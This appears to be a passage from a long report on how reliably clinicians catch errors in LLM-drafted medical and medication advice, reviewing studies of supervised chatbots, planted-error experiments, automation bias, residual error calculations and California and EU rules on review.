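The study was a simulation in which actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, half of them involving conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. The actors went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE (which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash), once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision), and once with an early-career primary care physician. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice.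 More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and an independent group of physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was correct (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
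| Share of the recommended next steps that the plan included (automated grading) | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did well against the human groups, though its lead on management plans was small and all three groups left out most of the recommended steps. It was strongest at choosing tests, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at arranging follow-up. On treatments, these two groups performed about equally well and both beat the early-career physicians. The main results do not separate medicines from other treatments, so they give no error rate for medication plans.

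The rule against advice mattered for medicines in at least one case. Before the reviewing physician had seen the plan, an early-career physician discussing the dose of an epilepsy drug during pregnancy told the patient that it was important to adjust the dose.

Vedadi and colleagues caution that the comparison probably underestimates the human clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. The results for the reviewing physicians, which do not depend on that comparison, are less favorable to sign-off. The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half of the scenarios. But when the independent raters compared the notes before and after editing, they found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the management plans. The edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in about 22%. Raters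 approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

The raters may have been wrong, or they may have wanted something different from the notes than the reviewers did, since some reviewers were editing with billing or the patient's understanding in mind. The reviewers did seem to correct false details consistently, according to the researchers' reading of the cases. They corrected one potentially serious error, in which g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Omissions are harder to notice, so the edits may have helped with false details but not with gaps in the plan. The study cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody planted known errors in the notes.

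Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. The physicians found reviewing hard work, partly because g-AMIE's notes were so long. In interviews, they also complained that the screen gave them too little freedom to contact the patient directly or arrange more urgent care.

### A physician watching the conversation

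If a patient mentions chest pain during a chat, a physician who opens the case hours later may be too late. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a physician watch every conversation live. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults, all real patients with an upcoming urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic, chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. The analysis covers the 98 who then saw a clinician. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become too slow.

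Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and, if they asked, about next steps to discuss at the appointment. It also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the researchers withheld these plans from patients and clinicians. The study therefore tested supervised history-taking and provides little evidence about supervised medication advice. Physicians later rated AMIE's plans and the treating clinicians' plans without knowing their source. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

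Seven internal medicine physicians took turns supervising the chats by video call while patients shared their screens. They had instructions to interrupt if the patient asked to stop, or if they saw a risk of self-harm or harm to others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm. They never had to. After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

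The reported number of corrections varies. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three conversations in which the supervisor made remarks to the patient. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* both report that, in this version, supervisors caught one false statement and added clinical information in five conversations. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*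 (2026) puts the total at up to six. So physicians corrected or added something in roughly 3% to 6% of conversations, depending on the version and perhaps on what counted as a clarification.

A low rate could mean that AMIE made few mistakes or that supervisors let small ones pass. Separate raters later judged the conversations favourably, finding the medication history inadequate in only one, but they were scoring quality, not looking for errors the supervisor had missed. The study also had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where medication advice is often difficult.

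Under live supervision, unlike ordinary sign-off, the patient reads each message before anyone has approved it. A supervisor can correct a wrong date a few minutes later without much harm, and can probably do the same with a wrong dose if the patient is still on the call, but the protection weakens if the patient has left. Review can take longer with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Brodeur and colleagues note that a physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, which is long enough for a patient to take a tablet.

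In the Boston study, the treating clinician was also supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment, as a further check. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported that they had not had a chance to review it. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, and some arrived too late to be useful. Clinicians found the transcript helpful in 33 of the 44 cases where they read it. But an organisation relying on this check to catch errors would have gone without it in more than a quarter of the cases with a survey.

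### Time saved and care taken

Having a physician watch every chat is too expensive for routine messages, so most of the pressure to save time applies to written drafts. Suppose a nurse takes four minutes to reply to a message, two to read it and check the record and two to write. A good draft saves most of the writing but none of the checking, and reading the draft carefully takes perhaps half a minute, so the nurse saves about a minute and a half. A colleague who approves the same draft after 20 seconds saves more than three and a half minutes, mostly by not checking the record. If the clinic's managers look only at minutes saved, they will think the colleague is using the system better.

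Clinicians' replies are also short, so drafts can save them less writing. The replies that clinicians had sent through the portal in Seegmiller and colleagues' sample averaged 55 words. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of that study, says in Dartmouth's announcement that physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians need to edit less than 30% of the content, and he thinks that at 75% they may as well start from scratch.

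Zhang and colleagues found that reviewing a model's drafts might not save physicians time, even when the drafts need very little editing. In their pilot, three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by Qwen3-8B and changed an average of only 8.3% of the content. Writing such a report by hand usually takes them at least 15 minutes. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on average, on a scale where 5 meant no change from writing by hand. The researchers attribute this to an "accountability paradox": the physicians remained responsible for every statement, so they checked every statement, however good the drafts were.

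The pilot was very small, and the physicians gave ratings instead of timing themselves. They reported one minor concern and no safety-critical ones, but nobody else checked whether they had missed any. Still, the explanation is convincing. Zhang and colleagues propose that physicians check selectively, based on the system's confidence. That would save time, but it would share escalation's weakness of relying on the system to detect its own mistakes.

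### What AB 3030 and the EU AI Act require

California law gives clinics a reason to review each message. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a human provider. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

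The exemption makes sense if the review is careful, because the reply is then close to what the provider might have written. But the patient no longer has any sign that a model was involved, so they have less reason to question a surprising dose. AB 3030 sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, so the nurse who checked the record and the colleague who spent 20 seconds on the draft could both claim to have read and reviewed it.

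Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that recommends doses is more likely to qualify, as a medical device, than software that rewords a pharmacy label.

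The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which generally include medical devices.

Neither AB 3030 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they catch. In California, a clinic can leave the AI notice off a message even if the provider who reviewed it missed a tenfold overdose.

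## How often reviewing clinicians catch wrong medication advice

To measure a catch rate, researchers need drafts they already know are wrong, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the errors. A pharmacist takes some correct drafts, changes a weekly dose to a daily one or deletes a warning, and mixes the altered drafts with others that need no correction. Clinicians then review all of them much as they would at work, without knowing which are wrong. If ten nurses each review the same five wrong drafts, and 20 of those 50 reviews end in a safe reply, the catch rate is 40%.

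Researchers can also use mistakes that the model made on its own, which are more realistic. But then an independent panel has to read every draft, including those the reviewers approved, because counting only the errors that reviewers reported would always give a catch rate of 100%. Even with a panel, errors that both the panel and the reviewers miss aren't counted, so the measured catch rate is higher than the true one.

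An edit should count as a correction only if it makes the advice safer. A nurse who changes "ibuprofen is fine" to "ibuprofen should be fine" has edited the draft without making it safer. A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error, so studies also need to count how often reviewers flag correct advice.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute

Clinicians' agreement with the model is much easier to measure than how often they catch its errors, because the log already records their decisions. But agreement doesn't reveal the catch rate. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer who rejects only the 20 harmful answers agrees with the model 98% of the time, and so does one who rejects 20 good answers and approves all the harmful ones. The catch rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100% when the agreement rate is 98%.

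Figures on how much clinicians use or edit drafts also don't measure how often they catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that researchers commonly measure message length and how much of the text clinicians change. Dartmouth reports that adapting a model to each physician's writing style can reduce editing by 26%, but a draft that needs less editing could still contain the same wrong dose.

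Low use of drafts isn't evidence that clinicians check them carefully. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so most unused drafts were probably unnecessary.

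### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues planted errors in draft replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

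Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only the first error directly concerned a medicine, or the first two if vaccines count. The last two drafts failed to recognise an emergency.

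Five to seven of the 20 physicians dealt adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis problem. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated every edited draft as properly checked would have counted those reviews as successes.

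The physicians were also more confident in the drafts than these results justify. Afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. Their good impression was understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but it means a clinic can't rely on reviewers' opinions to judge whether its review is working.

The catch rate is imprecise. For an error that seven of 20 physicians caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow the interval, but the study would still cover only four drafts. A tenfold overdose might be easier to spot than a misspelled drug name, and a missing warning about kidney disease might be harder. Neither summary names the model that wrote the drafts, but the choice of errors probably matters more than the choice of model.

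Physicians might do better or worse at work than they did in this study. No real patient was going to read these replies, so some participants may have checked less carefully than they normally would. But 22% of the drafts were wrong, which is probably a much higher share than in a system that a hospital has approved for use, and people tend to become less watchful when errors are rare.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about using models to find omissions in clinical notes, points out that physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is surprising because omissions are usually harder to notice, but the study included only four errors in total, too few to tell us much about the difference.

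### What reviewers catch in other tasks

Catch rates for related tasks vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, and treats this as an optimistic upper limit. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in text, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Those omissions were easier to catch because the remaining text showed that something was missing.

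Review worked much better on speech-recognition transcripts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, review removed all such errors from about 88% of the notes that had them. A misheard word often makes a sentence absurd, and the person who dictated the note knows what they said. A clinician reading an LLM's fluent but wrong dosing instruction has neither advantage.

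The closest comparison with Biro and colleagues' result comes from a study using multiple-choice medical questions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system that ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They could keep or change their own answer. Seeing CORA's answers raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

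The catch rate can be measured only on questions CORA got wrong. Chanda and colleagues report that on those questions, physicians who started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time. They kept it much less often when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. The 64.6% figure excludes physicians who didn't start with the right answer, and reviewers in a clinic sometimes won't know it either.

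By the paper's counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had initially been right in 48 of these and wrong in 44. After seeing CORA's answer, they kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 and switched to it in none of the 44. They therefore ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions, or 34%.

That is within the range from Biro and colleagues' study, though this may be a coincidence. The questions covered all of dermatology, including diagnosis, and came from benchmarks rather than patients. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, which should have made its mistakes easier to resist. Nurses approving drafts usually don't write down their own answer first.

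Physicians and CORA also tended to get the same questions wrong. Before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and in 27% of those where it was right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap determines whether a clinician and a model are safer together, because a second reader who gets the same cases wrong adds little protection.

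Some of the errors clinicians miss are ones they would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this for diagnosis. When physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software generated a wrong suggestion but didn't show it, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. The effect on the patient is the same whether the AI misled the physician or both made the same mistake, but the distinction matters to a clinic deciding whether a better review screen would help.

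### Pharmacists with an LLM to help them

In two studies of pharmacists, human prescribers made the errors and an LLM helped the pharmacist find them. When a clinician signs off on an LLM's advice, the errors are the LLM's, and the clinician may have no help finding them. A good result in these studies therefore supports using an LLM to check prescribers' work, but it doesn't show that clinicians can catch an LLM's mistakes.

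*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using 40 fictional cases containing 91 prescribing errors, based on errors from a Singapore hospital's records. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To get credit, they had to identify the problem and recommend an acceptable action that posed no significant risk to the patient.

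*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 62 of which senior pharmacists judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists reviewed half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with alerts from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. After two weeks they swapped, so one pharmacist reviewed each prescription alone and the other reviewed it with alerts. The software gave the model the official package insert for each drug.

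| | Ong: pharmacist alone | Ong: with LLM | Liu: pharmacist alone | Liu: with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors or inappropriate prescriptions | 46% | 61% | 55% (34 of 62) | 98% (61 of 62) |
| Dosing errors | 52% | 43% | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Ong and colleagues also found that accuracy on errors that could cause serious harm was 66% with the LLM, 1.5 times as high as without it. However, the overall differences between the pharmacists alone, the LLM alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Liu and colleagues incorrectly cite this study as having found significantly higher detection rates for the combination.

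The result in Ong and colleagues' study most relevant to sign-off is that pharmacists did worse on dosing errors with the LLM's suggestions than they did alone. The researchers suggest that Claude had not learned the most current dosing guidelines. With six pharmacists and different cases in each condition, the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the pharmacists sometimes trusted the model when it was wrong about the dose. Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect, perhaps because their model had access to the package insert.

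The improvement in Liu and colleagues' study was large and statistically significant, and the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Experienced pharmacists may not gain as much, and the system may not help with other kinds of error. None of the 213 prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The model had no information on kidney function, allergies or other medicines, so the study did not test advice that is generally right but wrong for a particular patient.

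Liu and colleagues' study includes a small direct test of people checking the LLM. Of the model's 77 alerts, 15 concerned prescriptions that the senior pharmacists had judged appropriate. The junior pharmacists correctly dismissed 10 (67%) of these false alarms and accepted the other five.

Even this figure depends on who decides what counts as an error. When the senior pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that the reviews had flagged, they changed their verdict on three. The published totals imply that these three were among the five false alarms the junior pharmacists had accepted. Excluding them leaves 10 of 12, or 83%. The recheck wasn't blinded, so the senior pharmacists may have been too willing to accept the alerts as correct. Accepting a false alarm is also usually less dangerous than approving a wrong dose, because it typically leads to an unnecessary query to the prescriber.

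The test could not show whether the pharmacists would notice a problem that the model had missed, because the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may not look closely at prescriptions the model hasn't flagged. They recommend regular checks of those prescriptions, which seems wise given how much faster the assisted reviews were.

### Replies that stay close to the draft

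An older study suggests how much a draft can influence the clinician who edits it. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists first replied to messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were acceptable to send. Each handled 26 messages.

In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologist thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or what the patient should do about it. The percentages are shares of assessments, not of drafts, because two oncologists assessed 56 of the drafts. The model that wrote the drafts is now obsolete.

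The findings about editing are probably less dated. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. The oncologists agreed with each other more when they started from a draft, with kappa for the content of their replies rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists were partly adopting GPT-4's judgement, not just its wording.

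Some of this influence may have helped patients, since GPT-4 explained more than the oncologists did and they may have kept its explanations because they were useful. But its drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell the patient to come in for an examination. An oncologist who edits a long, sensible draft about managing symptoms at home can easily forget to add an instruction that they would have included in their own two-sentence reply.

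Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that the oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable without editing. A catch rate can't be calculated from that figure or from the similarity between drafts and replies. The oncologists who edited the drafts also judged their safety, so a dangerous draft they failed to recognise would not appear among the 12 assessments that rated a draft harmful. Measuring the catch rate would have required an independent panel to assess both the drafts and the edited replies.

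### How many harmful errors get through

The residual error rate is p(1 − s), where p is the share of answers that contain a harmful error and s is the catch rate. If p is 2% and s is 30%, about the middle of the range from Biro and colleagues' study, the residual error rate is 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014. Of every 1,000 answers that patients receive, 14 would contain a harmful error, down from 20 before review.

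| Answers with a harmful error before review | Left per 1,000 if reviewers catch 30% | Left per 1,000 if they catch 60% | Left per 1,000 if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 7% | 49 | 28 | 7 |

If 2% of the system's answers contained a harmful error, reviewers would have to catch 95% of those errors to reduce the rate to one per 1,000 answers. If reviewers caught only 30%, the system would have to make harmful errors in only about 0.14% of its answers to reach the same rate.

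The result depends on what counts as harmful. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, respiratory physicians reviewed 45 wrong recommendations and judged 43 of them safe but not the best choice. The other two were potentially unsafe, both because the model had not adequately accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function. Calculating p from all 45 would make it more than 20 times as large as calculating it from only the two unsafe ones. The catch rate has to refer to the same kind of error as p, since reviewers might reasonably let a harmless imperfection pass.

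The formula also assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own. If they introduce a harmful error into a share a of the answers that were safe, then

residual error rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)a.

Even a small a matters, because almost all the answers start out safe. In the example, review removes six harmful errors per 1,000 answers. If reviewers spoiled 0.6% of the safe answers, they would add about six errors and cancel the benefit. Reviewers do sometimes make things worse. Physicians who edited notes from Google's g-AMIE system worsened the list of possible diagnoses more often than they improved it. In Liu and colleagues' study, the one inappropriate prescription that got through did so after the pharmacist overrode a correct alert from the model.

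Using a single value of s can also give the wrong estimate when the system changes. Suppose half of the harmful errors are wrong doses, which reviewers catch 50% of the time, and half are missing warnings, which they catch 10% of the time, so s averages 30%. The developer then connects the model to a drug reference that eliminates the wrong doses, and p falls from 2% to 1%. With s still at 30%, the formula gives seven remaining errors per 1,000 answers. The actual number is nine, because reviewers catch only 10% of the missing warnings that are left. That is still fewer than the 14 per 1,000 before the change.

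An upgrade would also lower s if the errors that remain are the ones clinicians find hard too, as the overlap in Chanda and colleagues' data suggests they might be. Reviewers may also check less carefully as errors become rarer, which would lower s further. A catch rate measured on last year's model is therefore a rather weak predictor of how well the same reviewers will do with this year's.

### From wrong answers to injured patients

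A residual error rate measures how often answers contain errors that could injure someone. Such an error might cause no injury because the patient ignores the advice, a pharmacist notices the problem, or the patient follows the advice without being harmed. Estimating how many injuries result from 14 harmful errors per 1,000 answers would require studies that follow patients after they receive the guidance.

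Biro and colleagues used a simulation, Ong and colleagues used fictional cases, and Chen and colleagues used invented messages. Liu and colleagues reviewed real prescriptions, but they did so retrospectively and had no contact with the patients. None of the four studies measured harm to patients.

*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of research on AI in pharmacy, found 196 papers that discussed the risk that inaccurate output could harm patients. Most of those that mentioned fabricated statements did so superficially, without examining the harm they might cause.

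Newer studies of drafts and prescribing tools have similar gaps. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages and preferred those from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. The study did not measure patient outcomes, and the researchers say it does not establish clinical safety.

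In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) found no prescribing errors among healthcare professionals who used an LLM tool in a simulation, compared with six and eight in groups using other forms of guidance. This result is promising for the tool, but it could mean either that the tool gave no wrong advice or that the professionals caught all of it.

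Evidence on harm is lacking partly because studies would need very large samples. If one in 20 patients who receive a harmful error is injured, then in the earlier example unreviewed answers would injure 1 patient per 1,000 and reviewed answers 0.7. A trial would need roughly 150,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and researchers would have to send unreviewed medication advice to half of the patients.

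Measuring the catch rate costs far less than measuring how often missed errors injure patients. A hospital can add a few dozen drafts with planted errors to its nurses' ordinary queue, as long as the software stops those drafts from reaching patients. The test wouldn't measure injuries, but it would replace a figure based on 20 physicians in a simulation with one for the hospital's own staff in their normal working conditions.

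## Why reviewers miss errors and what improves the check

A nurse who skims a draft because the last 50 were fine may approve bad advice, and so may a careful nurse who can't see that the patient takes a blood thinner. Reading more slowly would help only the nurse who skims, so a clinic that wants to catch more errors needs to know why its reviewers miss them before it chooses a remedy.

### Automation bias

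*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received a version with deliberate errors that the researchers had put into three of the six.

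Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, and the cases were about equally hard, the physicians who saw errors got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the affected cases.

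NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a flawed recommendation may be even larger. Unlike the participants, a nurse who has to sign off on a draft can't choose whether to read it.

Qazi and colleagues' trial tested diagnosis, not medication. It also compared flawed advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the level without AI. Because everyone in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the training, the results can't show how much the training helped, only that flawed advice still had a large effect afterward.

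Nurses, who handle many patient messages, were the main participants in a pilot by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 fictional cases with GPT-4 recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%), even though the software showed them after every case whether the recommendation had been right. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel and the researchers did not verify their licences, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

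Physicians showed similar deference to a fictitious AI in an experiment about drug treatment. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients. Labels attributed to an AI system described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels had no bearing on the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome as they went along, but still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, although the correct rating for both was 50.

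Physicians who viewed AI more favourably did not follow the labels significantly more than the others, so a clinic probably can't solve the problem by choosing sceptical reviewers. Reviewers at work also have less chance to learn from experience than these physicians did, because they rarely find out what happens to a patient after they approve a reply.

### Anchoring and omissions

Anchoring is the influence of a first version on later judgement. Unlike automation bias, it also affects reviewers who do check, and a colleague's draft could cause it as easily as a machine's. If a draft explains how to manage back pain at home, the reviewer tends to check the painkiller's dose and may never ask whether the patient should come in. In Chen and colleagues' study, the oncologists' replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts, which Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*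 describes as preclinical evidence of anchoring.

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page points to them, and anchoring makes them even harder to catch. *For the record* reports that omissions were also hard to identify in simulation studies of AI-written clinical notes. Reviewers can at least compare a note with a recording of the visit, but they have no equivalent source to compare with a reply to a patient.

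Long drafts make errors harder to catch. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts in Dartmouth's study of portal messages were often too long, yet skipped follow-up questions. The extra length takes time to read and makes the reply look more complete than it is.

### Volume and long runs of good answers

Some of the review volume is avoidable. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* notes that drafting replies even to messages that nobody answered added to the review burden at the New York health system. Careful editing is also slow. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes to edit a draft clinical note, or about 13 an hour. Portal replies are shorter, but a manager who expects 60 an hour allows one minute for each, including any time spent checking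 the patient's record.

Little direct evidence shows that time pressure makes reviewers catch fewer errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions. Choudhury and colleagues imposed a 45-second limit on one of their two sets of cases, but the cases also differed, so the study can't isolate the limit's effect. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a nurse gets for a message, and the errors still misled them. More time is probably necessary for a good check, but it isn't enough.

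Reviewers also have a reason to welcome drafts. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 80% of the physicians agreed that drafts reduced their cognitive workload, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. This was presumably partly because they did less checking.

If 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, a reviewer reads about 49 good ones for every bad one, and each good one makes careful checking seem less necessary. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations why attention fades in long, repetitive tasks, including fatigue and the mindlessness that comes with monotony.

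*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so the study can't show how much that run contributed to the drop in accuracy, but in a clinic such a run could last for weeks.

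### Missing records and unfamiliar drugs

A reviewer can't catch an interaction with a drug that is missing from the patient's medication list. Reviewers can also miss errors when the relevant information exists but is hard to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If a kidney test result is in another hospital's records, nothing on the screen contradicts the draft, and the difficulty of checking makes the reviewer more inclined to trust it. Access to full records is also in dispute in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot.

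Reviewers have a similar problem when the question falls outside their field, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the draft. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured how much wrong advice misled clinicians diagnosing ear infections. An index above 1 means the advice moved clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for clinicians with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years, and 0.9 for those with more. But experience doesn't transfer very well between fields, so a nurse with 20 years in cardiology may know little more than a student about tapering an anti-seizure drug.

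Having the model explain its guidance won't reliably help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to check it, because an LLM can write a fluent justification for a wrong dose as easily as for a right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Judging before reading

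A clinic can ask reviewers to note what the reply should cover before they see the draft. The nurse reads the patient's message and record, writes a line such as "no anti-inflammatories, ask about bleeding", and then opens the draft. This is mainly meant to reduce anchoring, but it also helps with omissions because the nurse has a note to compare with the draft. The step might add half a minute to each message, which is a large part of the time a draft saves, and busy reviewers may type "ok" to get past the box.

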